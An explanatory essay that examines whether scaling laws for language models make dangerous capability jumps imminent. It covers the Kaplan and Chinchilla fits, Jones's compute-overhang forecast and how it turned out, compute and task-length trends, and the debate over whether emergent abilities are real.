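# Do scaling laws make dangerous AI capabilities imminent and inevitable?

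## What scaling laws say, and the argument built on them

A scaling law is a formula that relates a language model's average prediction error to the model's size, the amount of text it learns from, or the computing power used to train it. Researchers obtain one by training many models, most of them small, and fitting a curve to their errors. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by researchers at OpenAI, made the idea famous. The Chinese company Baidu had found similar curves some years earlier. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), from Google's DeepMind, later corrected the 2020 paper on an important point.

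Some people conclude from these formulas that anyone who trusts the curve and pays for the next increase in scale can produce large and possibly dangerous jumps in what models can do. They think the spread of this knowledge alone changes the risk. Others dispute nearly every step of the argument. Judging between them requires knowing what the formulas cover, which is less than the word "law" suggests.

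### Loss, parameters, data and compute

A language model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The web text that Kaplan and colleagues used had about 1.4 tokens per word. Each prediction is scored by the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The score is 0.69 if that probability was one half, 2.30 if it was one in ten, and zero if it was one. The loss is the average of these scores over a large body of text, measured in nats, and lower is better. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because writers are not wholly predictable.

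A model's size, N, is the number of parameters it has, which are the adjustable numbers inside it. In training, the model is shown text and its parameters are repeatedly adjusted by small amounts to lower the loss. The amount of training data, D, is the number of tokens processed during training. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Training compute, C, is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the training run. A rule of thumb, C ≈ 6ND, relates it to the other two quantities. For each token, the model uses every parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to six per parameter per token. For GPT-3, this gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues measure compute in petaflop/s-days.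 A petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second, and GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days to train.

### The Kaplan law

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor, wherever one starts. The area of a square is a familiar case: double the side and the area goes up fourfold, whether the square is a stamp or a field. For a quantity y that falls as x grows, the general form is y = k/x^a. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

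log y = log k − a log x

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −a. So if both axes of a chart are logarithmic, with each mark ten times the one before, a power law shows up as a straight line. Part of its appeal is that anyone with a ruler can extend it.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with anywhere from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on data sets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They left out of N the parameters that merely store the vocabulary, because the lines came out cleaner that way. Loss followed a power law in model size, in data and in compute, provided that neither of the other two was the bottleneck. The shape of the network hardly mattered: the ratio of its width to its depth could vary fortyfold with little effect. Their law for compute is

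L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss and C₀ is about 310 million petaflop/s-days. C here means compute well spent, on a model of the best size for the budget. C₀ only sets the height of the line. It depends on how one cuts text into tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues attach no deeper meaning to it. The exponent, 0.050, is the slope.

Under this law, multiplying compute by 100 multiplies the loss by 100^−0.05, or about 0.79, a drop of roughly a fifth. For instance, going from 1 petaflop/s-day to 100 lowers the loss from 2.66 nats to 2.11, which raises the typical probability (a geometric average) the model assigns to the right token from 7 percent to 12 percent. The loss falls slowly, and halving it takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times. But the regularity of the trend impressed people, because it held across eight orders of magnitude of compute.

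Kaplan and colleagues knew that the trend could not continue forever, because a pure power law heads towards zero loss and text is too unpredictable for any model to reach zero. Their equations also contradicted each other at larger scales. The recipe they recommended added data so slowly that the predicted loss would eventually fall below what that much data could support. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of training compute, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-3, which came out a few months later, used about a third of the central estimate.

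### What Hoffmann and colleagues changed

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula with the floor built in:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

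Training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model must be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using extra compute mostly to increase model size. Hoffmann and colleagues summarise that advice as making the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger when compute grows tenfold. Their own results favour equal growth, about 3.2 times each. They estimated the best model size in three ways and found that it grows as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, compared with 0.73 in the earlier paper.

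Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the claim on a large model. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher scored 60.0 percent.

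Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the original error on how Kaplan's team had scheduled the reduction in the size of the network's adjustments during training. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result and traced it to other causes: the computation required by the network's last layer, the length of the warm-up phase at the start of training, and optimizer settings that need to change with scale. After they corrected these, their results agreed very closely with Hoffmann's.

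The published numbers in Hoffmann's formula were also inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the colours and positions of the dots in one of Hoffmann's charts and refitted the curve. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding one exponent had made the errors worse. The published confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

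| Symbol | What it stands for | Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | Besiroglu and colleagues, refit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E | loss of an ideal predictor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | scale of the size penalty | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | how fast the size penalty shrinks | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | scale of the data penalty | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | how fast the data penalty shrinks | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The refit supports the main finding. Hoffmann's original estimates for the formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but the team had used 20 for Chinchilla. The new estimates also imply about 20.

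With the refitted values, Gopher's predicted loss is 1.82 + 0.05 + 0.13, or 2.00, where 1.82 is the floor, 0.05 is the penalty for limited model size and 0.13 is the penalty for limited data. Chinchilla's is 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, or about 1.97. If Chinchilla had a hundred times the compute, split evenly so that N and D each grew tenfold, its loss would fall to about 1.89. That is a drop of under 5 percent, compared with the 21 percent the Kaplan law would have predicted, but the part of the loss above the floor would shrink by more than half. The size of the improvement therefore depends a good deal on whether one measures from zero or from the floor, and the formula doesn't show how much the last tenth of a nat matters in practice. Kaplan and colleagues guessed that distance from the floor might be the more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in it could bring a significant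 gain in quality.

### Conditions on the law

Scaling laws are curves fitted to data. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws, and that without one it is hard to know when to trust them. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in their frontier, so projections from very small models disagreed with projections from larger ones, and they had only two comparable runs at full scale. Researchers are still correcting the fitting methods. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in the most widely used of Hoffmann's three methods, which fits a parabola to find the best model size for each compute budget.

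A scaling law also depends on how the models used to fit it were trained. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) examined fits in which every run had the same ratio of tokens to parameters. When applied to runs at other ratios, Kaplan's form of the law accounted on average for half of the variation in loss, and Hoffmann's form for 78 percent. Developers do use other ratios. Twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, but a smaller model trained on far more tokens is cheaper to run.

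The formula also has no term for time. It predicts the loss for a given amount of compute, but whether and when anyone will use that much compute depends on money, chips and decisions. The claim that dangerous capabilities are imminent therefore needs evidence beyond the scaling law.

### The argument in five steps

The case for alarm runs like this:

1. Loss falls predictably as training compute grows.
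2. Lower loss brings new abilities.
3. Some of those abilities are dangerous, such as carrying out a network attack unaided.
4. The next step up in compute is affordable.
5. Whoever learns all this has a reason to take that step.

A capability jump is a large rise in what models can do within one generation or within months. If the five hold, anyone with enough money can achieve one, and some of the new capabilities may cause severe harm.

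*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer Gwern published after GPT-3 appeared, argues for the first, second and fourth steps. It points out that the curves had not bent at 175 billion parameters, that GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt though nobody had designed it to, and that it was cheap by the standards of governments and large companies. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic whose authors include Kaplan and McCandlish, supports the third and fifth steps. It warns that larger models may have harmful abilities that smaller ones lack, and argues that predictable returns drive developers to build larger models.

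Loss predicts ability less reliably than compute predicts loss. Kaplan and colleagues left the relationship between loss and ability for future work. Chinchilla is decent evidence that the relationship holds on average, since it scored higher than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and lower on only four. But even when the average improves, results on any one downstream task (a specific test or job, such as arithmetic or coding) can still be very surprising, and some researchers report emergent abilities, which seem absent in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones.

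The affordability step draws on the idea of an overhang, a gap between what people could build with existing resources and what they have built. Such a gap can close suddenly once someone acts. In a post quoted in Slashdot's *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, the machine-learning researcher Andy Jones worried that GPT-3 had revealed an overhang and would set off projects a hundred times larger.

Unlike the other steps, the fifth is about knowledge and motive. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Bostrom's examples of hazardous data include the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. He also includes idea hazards, and *Types of information hazards*, a digest of his categories, explains that a general idea can create risk even without a detailed specification. A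 scaling law fits that description fairly well. The exact exponents are useful to specialists, but anyone who controls a budget can use the general finding that scaling up has kept working, along with a rough estimate of how much improvement to expect from a given increase in scale.

When a developer plans a run many times larger than any before, it is usually feasible to train the model only once, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out. The run would be a gamble without a scaling law, which lets the developer train a series of small models, fit a line to their results, and estimate the large model's performance before paying for it. The largest run in one of Hoffmann's sets of trials used 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than one 190th of what Chinchilla used, and the prediction that a smaller model would perform better held up. Ganguli and colleagues say that scaling laws "de-risk" investment in this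 way and turn trial and error into something closer to engineering, where developers can weigh the cost of a result against its value.

The record after 2020 supports this. Hoffmann and colleagues describe a field that kept training larger models because of Kaplan's result, many of them on about 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 was. Developers were following a published rule that got the balance between model size and training data wrong. By the refitted formula, a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter reaches Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute, so knowing this simple ratio saves developers money.

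However, a scaling law changes what organisations do only if they believe it. Gwern thought the scaling hypothesis was so unpopular that few organisations would change course after GPT-3, let alone start an arms race. On that view, an idea can be public for some time and have little effect.

The main objections attack the argument in different places:

| Objection | What it denies |
| --- | --- |
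| Data, money or training methods will run out | Step 4, or step 1 beyond the range that anyone has measured |
| The curves do not foretell particular abilities | Step 2 as a basis for forecasts, and with it any forecast of the dangerous abilities in step 3 |
| Publicising the laws speeds up development | No step; it relies on step 5 and concludes that researchers should keep quiet |
| Withholding results achieves little | That silence would keep others from learning what step 5 requires |
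| Nothing about this is inevitable | The move from "has a reason" in step 5 to "will" |

Even if the second objection is right, it is not very reassuring. If nobody can tell from the loss which abilities a larger model will have, nobody can use it to predict a dangerous ability or to rule one out. Ganguli and colleagues accept both that loss falls smoothly with scale and that specific abilities appear unpredictably, and they think this combination makes large models hard to manage.

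Even if all five steps are true, they do not establish that dangerous capabilities are inevitable. Cost, law, fear or an agreement with rivals can outweigh a reason to build. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the work of 75 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that "nothing about the future of AI is inevitable" and that the outcome depends on the decisions of societies and governments. That is a claim about what they could decide, and the experts disagreed about how fast the technology would move. Some thought a slowdown was by far the most likely course, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely.

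## The case that scaling laws put large jumps within reach

In July 2020, two months after OpenAI described GPT-3, Andy Jones published "Are we in an AI overhang?", a post estimating whether companies could afford a large jump in scale. He feared and expected projects a hundred times larger than GPT-3 from Google, Facebook and similar firms, "with timelines measured in months".

### Jones's estimate

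Jones used an estimate that the compute for GPT-3 cost about $5 million, and guessed from the length of the author list and the size of OpenAI that labour cost another $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital goods, which he rounded to a total of $100 billion a year. Scaling up a hundredfold would cost $500 million at GPT-3's price per operation, so a budget of $1 billion would leave room for waste and still be only one percent of that total. Waymo, the self-driving car company, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology that Jones thought would take much longer to reach the market.

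Jones also thought the $5 million was on the high side. It assumes Nvidia V100 chips at $10,000 each, running at 30 trillion operations per second, which works out at about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day if the chips last a year. A $1,000 gaming card of the time could do 125 trillion operations per second on its specialised circuits, which lowers the price to about $25 per petaflop/s-day. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A run 100 times that size would cost $364 million at the high price and $9 million at the low one. Jones doubted that anyone could get near $25 in practice, because GPT-3 would then have come much sooner, and he treated it as a lower bound.

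Money was only one possible limit, and he went through seven others.

| Possible constraint | Jones's reasoning | His judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breakdown of the scaling law | Kaplan and colleagues expected trouble near 10,000 petaflop/s-days, far less than the money could buy | Unsure: longer passages of text might push the limit back, or he had misunderstood the paper |
| Length of text | GPT-3 handles 2,048 tokens at a time, and in the simplest design the cost grows with the square of the length | Many plausible fixes, though perhaps not within months |
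| Data | A model 1,000 times larger would want 10 trillion tokens; the world's 130 million books hold more words than that | He would be surprised if this was the limit |
| Networking | Connecting 500,000 chips is a different problem from connecting 500 | Possibly serious; testing a way round it might take more than months |
| Chip supply | GPT-3 needed about 1 percent of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales | Nvidia could make more, but hardly within months |
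| Thin profits | If many firms build such models, competition drives profits towards zero | Unimportant while so much human work remains to be replaced |
| Cost of use | A dollar buys 500 pages from GPT-3; a model 1,000 times larger would charge $2 a page | Still very cheap |

In three of these rows, Jones concedes that the fix might take longer than months, which undercuts his timetable. The row on chips undercuts it most. If GPT-3 used one percent of a quarter's chip sales, a single run a hundred times larger on the same hardware would use up the whole quarter's sales, and Jones was imagining several companies attempting such a run at once.

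The 2022 correction to the scaling law, by Hoffmann and colleagues, changes the row on data. Jones assumed the data requirement would grow with the square root of compute, which is close to what they found, but he started from GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, and by their results GPT-3 was trained on too little text for its size. By one of their methods, a model trained with about 500 times GPT-3's compute needs 26.5 trillion tokens, while Jones allowed only 10 trillion for 1,000 times the compute. But the correction also removes his first worry, which came from Kaplan's advice to add data slowly.

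Jones thought the industry could pay for a model 100 to 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 in the very near term. He wrote that what happened next would depend on whether a model 1,000 times larger was obviously better than people at a wide range of paid work. If it was, investment would rise sharply, perhaps to as much as $1 trillion, about the same share of the economy as the Apollo programme took. If it wasn't, he hoped progress would fall back to the pace of the 2010s.

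### Why Google had not already done it

Readers of the post asked why Google hadn't taken the next step if it was so cheap. Google had invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, and had far more money than OpenAI.

Gwern bases his answer on the strong scaling hypothesis, which he defines in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. It holds that once researchers have a network design that works at any size, they need only train ever larger networks for ever more sophisticated behaviour to emerge. Nobody has to design this behaviour, because developing it is the easiest way for the network to do well on all its data.

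Gwern argues for this by looking at what a model still has to learn as its loss, measured in bits per character, falls. A program that knows nothing about text needs 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is brings that down to around 5, learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4, and at around 2 the sentences start to make sense. The errors that remain by then are rare and hard to fix. A model that picks "he" or "she" at random makes mistakes that no reader could miss, yet getting every such pronoun right would lower its loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. People reach about 0.7 bits, and Gwern estimated that the models were more than 0.4 bits behind. He thinks reasoning, causality and a grasp of other people's motives must all be learned somewhere in that gap, so a small drop in loss late in the curve could bring a large gain in ability.

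Gwern wrote that he had never found this convincing, since the last few bits might require more text than exists or networks of absurd size. GPT-3 changed his mind. He extended its curve by another factor of 1,000 in compute and got a fall in loss from 1.73 to 1.24, or 28 percent. For comparison, he said that the loss had halved between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but his 3.3 for GPT-2 is in bits and his 1.73 for GPT-3 is in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 in nats, so the drop was only about 25 percent. Correcting this strengthens his case, because the next drop would be slightly bigger than the one that had impressed him. His pure power law has no floor, though, and probably exaggerates how far the loss can fall. He wrote "I don't know" about which abilities the drop would bring, and he knew of nobody else who did.

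On this view, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had the resources to train a model like GPT-3 earlier but didn't believe that scaling would work. There is good evidence that they had the resources. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, finds that the first two models to pass 10²³ FLOP were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing programs of 2017. Gwern cites an estimate that AlphaGo Zero used about half as much compute as GPT-3, which came out three years later.

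The evidence about what the laboratories believed is weaker, because it comes from one outsider's reading of their behavior. Gwern thought Google Brain, Google's research group, was too practical to spend heavily on anything it could not soon put into a product such as Google Translate. He thought DeepMind expected to reach general intelligence by reproducing the brain module by module over another decade or two, and felt no hurry because it had so much talent and private code. In his view, OpenAI had less money and fewer people and could never have beaten DeepMind by the same method, so it had little to lose by betting everything on scale. He thought rivals could copy the result fairly easily if they wanted to, but lacked "the courage of their convictions".

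This makes knowledge the missing ingredient. Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that the one secret of the atomic bomb worth keeping was that it could be built, because a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already halfway there. The parallel is loose, because Kaplan's curves and the GPT-3 paper were both public by the end of May 2020, yet 152 days after the GPT-3 paper Gwern could not find another model with even a tenth of GPT-3's parameters. Google had the knowledge, in the sense of access to the result, but lacked the willingness to stake money on it, which Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, called conviction.

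Some commenters under Jones's post suggested a duller explanation, that Google had no obvious use for such an expensive model. Others replied that better machine summaries of web pages and advertisements would be worth billions to it. One compared Google to the carmakers, who could have decided at any time in the previous 15 years that the future was electric and were still slow to switch. (There was also some argument about whether the post would itself push rivals to compete.)

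### How the forecast turned out

Nine months after the post, a reader pointed out that nobody had announced anything close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. Jones agreed and said he found his post "pretty 'shrill'" and wished he had made more concrete predictions. He admitted that "reality has substantially undershot my fears". He still saw a substantial chance of a model ten times larger within 18 months, but thought a hundredfold increase very unlikely in that time.

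The mistake he singled out was assuming that other people had reacted to GPT-3 roughly as he had. The model had changed his views enormously, but he knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it, even among people he would have expected to. He still believed that AI projects could have vastly larger budgets, but persuading the people who controlled those budgets was "apparently much harder than I thought", and he was not unhappy about that.

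We can trace training compute over several years fairly well. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists it for Gopher and PaLM, and Epoch AI has estimated it for later models.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 5.46 × 10²³ | 1.7 |
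| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 67 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 160 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 120 |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 1,500 |

The hundredfold increase therefore took more than three years if Gemini Ultra was the first model to reach it. Epoch AI rates its estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra as low-precision, so GPT-4 may have reached it nine months earlier. Llama 3.1-405B is the first model above that level with a high-precision estimate, because Meta published its size and the amount of training data. Even the tenfold model was late or only just on time. PaLM fell slightly short of ten times and appeared 21 months after the post, or about a year after Jones's second forecast.

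It's less clear whether this refutes the overhang or only its timing. Jones was right that a step of this size was affordable. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put the cost of the most advanced models in 2025 at hundreds of millions of dollars, which is within his $1 billion figure, and the largest had by then used more than 1,000 times GPT-3's training compute. Chips had improved a lot since 2020, so this doesn't show that the same run would have been affordable then. But nobody took the first hundredfold step at that time, even though it would have been affordable on Jones's figures.

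He was wrong that the gap would close suddenly. A sudden closing would appear as a jump above the existing trend, but Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes just under three years. This is very fast by the standards of most industries, but it is gradual, and each stage requires approval for a new, larger budget.

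GPT-3 also did little to trigger spending on the scale Jones feared. Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* reported in May 2022 that DeepMind and Google Brain were now prioritising scaling and that the scaling curves had still not bent. It also predicted that the large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly, which Gwern later called his most important wrong prediction. ChatGPT came out that November, and according to Gwern, nobody inside or outside OpenAI had realised how popular it would be. Its popularity created what he calls a "Sputnik moment", which panicked the large companies and led Google to merge its two laboratories.

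This fits Gwern's claim that conviction was the missing ingredient. It fits less well with the idea that anyone who learns the scaling law will act on it, since the executives had the curves for more than two years and responded most strongly to a chatbot. A defender of the overhang can still say that only the date was wrong. I think that is a fair defense of the claim about money, but the claim that the gap will close suddenly can hardly be proven wrong without a date.

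Jones was also wrong about what would happen at 1,000 times the scale of GPT-3. He reasoned that either models would be obviously better than people at a wide range of paid work, or progress would slow to the pace of the 2010s. Grok-3 reached that scale without being obviously better, yet progress didn't slow to that pace. Companies kept increasing their spending on models that were useful but still well short of replacing people.

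### The view in 2025 and 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the case in *Three Observations* (2025). His first observation is that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", and that people can apparently spend arbitrary amounts of money and get predictable gains. The second is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. The third is that the value of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially, so he sees no reason for exponential growth in investment to stop soon.

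The logarithm is a reasonable summary of the curves. Under Kaplan's law each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, so successive increases bring roughly similar improvements. But each step costs ten times as much as the last, which makes it a terrible investment unless the third observation holds, and Altman offers no measurement to support that observation. He also writes "intelligence" where the scaling laws measure loss, and he runs a company that needs investors to believe him. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released later that month, did not help his case. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes it as widely seen as disappointing, though it argues that the race to scale up isn't over.

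By 2026 the strongest version of the case rested on a different trend, the growing length of the tasks that models can complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June of that year, relies on measurements by the evaluation group METR. METR defines a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person, and looks for the length at which a model succeeds on half its attempts. Claude Opus 3 managed software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours a year after that. Anthropic estimates that the length now doubles roughly every four months, down from every seven. If that pace holds, it expects models to complete tasks of several days in 2026 and several weeks in 2027.

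The forecast for 2027 doesn't depend much on the recent speed-up. Starting from 12 hours in March 2026, doubling every four months gives about 460 hours by December 2027, or 11 working weeks. Doubling every seven months gives 96 hours, which is still more than two working weeks. But the forecast does depend on the trend continuing. Anthropic accepts that the curve may turn out to be S-shaped, or that energy and chips may run short, but considers a stall unlikely because no ability it can measure has yet levelled off. The measurements are also becoming less reliable at the top of the range. METR found that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, could work for at least 16 hours, which is near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

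Developers can check a scaling law for loss on small models, but they can't check METR's trend that way, because it tracks task length over calendar time. The trend combines the effects of larger training runs, better training methods, better chips and bigger budgets, and nobody can run a small experiment to find out whether they will all continue. It is still useful to forecasters because it measures something closer to useful work than loss does, and because it gives dates. A scaling law may therefore be good evidence that a jump is within reach, but anyone who says the jump will come next year is relying on the calendar trend.

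Capabilities can also improve without a matching increase in training compute. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, by then a year old, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Yet the length of tasks that AI models could complete had grown about eightfold between March 2025 and March 2026. Developers now disclose little about their training, so there may well have been larger runs that Epoch could not identify. Still, the published record doesn't show that a matching increase in training compute produced the growth in task length.

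Anthropic has gone beyond extrapolating trends and predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction but calls it unlikely to come true. It also says that a more precise prediction, with intermediate ones that people could check, would have been better.

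## The case that the curves do not foretell dangerous abilities

A developer can't tell from a forecast of loss whether a model will be able to break into a computer network, or even add two numbers. Ganguli and colleagues made this gap the focus of their 2022 paper. The curves attract investment in larger models, but nobody can list a model's specific abilities, including the dangerous ones, before it exists. Ganguli and colleagues expected developers to keep building larger models anyway, for profit, scientific curiosity and prestige.

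### Smooth averages and abrupt skills

Their clearest example is three-digit addition. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in several sizes, and every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 percent of the sums right. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8 percent right, and the one with 175 billion got 80 percent. Anyone who had only the small models would have seen a nearly flat line over several orders of magnitude and could hardly have predicted the improvement in the larger ones.

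DeepMind's Gopher shows a similar jump on MMLU, the exam-style test, where guessing scores 25 percent. The versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent, and the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60. The third example, a family of Google models that write programs, is weaker evidence of a break in the trend because it rests on a single doubling in size. The share of programs that solved a given problem barely changed over a roughly hundredfold increase in model size, then rose from 6 to 13 percent when the model grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters.

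Loss can stay smooth through all this because any one task is a tiny part of the text. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model's loss on those tokens drops from 2.3 nats to 0.1, raising the probability it assigns to the right answer from 10 percent to 90 percent. The overall average loss falls by about 0.00002 nats, far too little to see on a scaling chart. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are much easier to predict than conditions on a particular day.

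Other abilities go unnoticed because nobody thinks to test for them. To show this, Ganguli's team asked its own language models to predict whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. The team hadn't built the models for this and thinks nobody should use them for it. Accuracy rose with size, and the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached 63 percent. COMPAS, a risk-scoring program that journalists had already criticised as inaccurate and racially biased, reached 66 percent. When the prompt mentioned race, the largest model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. The racial disparity grew smoothly with model size rather than jumping suddenly, so someone could have plotted it in advance, but only if they had thought of the task.

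Bowman (2023) writes in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that a laboratory training a larger model than any before it is "buying a mystery box". The laboratory can be confident of getting valuable new abilities, but it can say little about which ones or how to prepare for them. Two of the abilities that made GPT-3 important fit this description. Researchers apparently found out only after training that the model could learn practical tasks from a few examples in its prompt. They found out only several months after its public release that it did better on hard problems when asked to write out its reasoning.

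Forecasters have underestimated progress even when they knew which abilities would be tested. Bowman describes a competition in the summer of 2021 in which professional forecasters, who could consult specialists and had a cash incentive, predicted the best scores on two tests for each of the next four years. A year later, the best scores were already well above their consensus for 2024.

### Are the jumps real?

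Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, collected many more such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. Performance on each emergent ability stays close to random guessing up to some scale and then climbs well above it. They argue that nobody can therefore predict these abilities by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

They list the scale at which each ability first appeared. A few of their entries are:

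| Ability | Model family | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding 8-digit numbers, with training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | 40 million |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Gaining from written-out reasoning on maths problems | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ | 68 billion |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
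| Answering truthfully where people hold common misconceptions | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 280 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

The largest version of GPT-3 failed the test in the last row, and its developers suspected the network's design or the way they had trained it. They suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM later passed the test without any such redesign, using about eight times GPT-3's compute. So even GPT-3's developers had mistaken a lack of scale for a design flaw.

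But the table also shows that these thresholds aren't fixed. LaMDA, another Google model family, needed about 10²³ FLOP for the simple arithmetic that GPT-3 managed with about a fifth of that. In the first row, a tiny model that had learned to write out its working could begin to add 8-digit numbers with about 1/3,500 of the compute that GPT-3 needed for shorter sums without that help. Wei and colleagues say that the scale at which an ability appears isn't a permanent property of the ability, and that better data could lower it. A new technique might therefore bring out a dangerous ability in a model that already exists.

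Others doubted that the jumps were there at all. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that researchers create most of them through their choice of score. The argument starts from the definition of loss. If a model's loss on a token is L, the probability it gives to the right token is

p = exp(−L)

When L falls smoothly as the model grows, p rises smoothly. Now suppose that an answer has k tokens and the test gives a point only if all of them are right. If each token is right or wrong independently of the others, the chance of a point is

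p^k = exp(−kL)

and for a long answer this stays near zero until p is close to one. The same thing happens in any task with many steps. With ten steps, it looks like this:

| Chance that each step succeeds | Average number of steps that succeed | Chance that all ten succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

The middle column describes a model that was already good and got somewhat better. The right-hand column describes a model that went from mostly failing to mostly succeeding. Both columns describe the same model. (Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the independence assumption is false, but say that the results still have the right shape.)

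The sums from Ganguli's paper fit this fairly well. If each answer has three digits and the model gets each one right or wrong independently, then a model that gets 8 percent of the sums right gets each digit right 43 percent of the time, and one that gets 80 percent right gets each digit right 93 percent of the time. The small models, which got under 1 percent of the sums right, could still have been getting each digit right up to about a fifth of the time. The improvement is large, but it no longer seems to start from nothing.

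Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of marking each answer all or nothing, performance improved smoothly with model size rather than jumping. When they returned to all-or-nothing scoring but used many more questions, they found that the small models also did better than chance. A 100-question test can't measure a success rate of one in a thousand, so a model with a weak ability can score zero.

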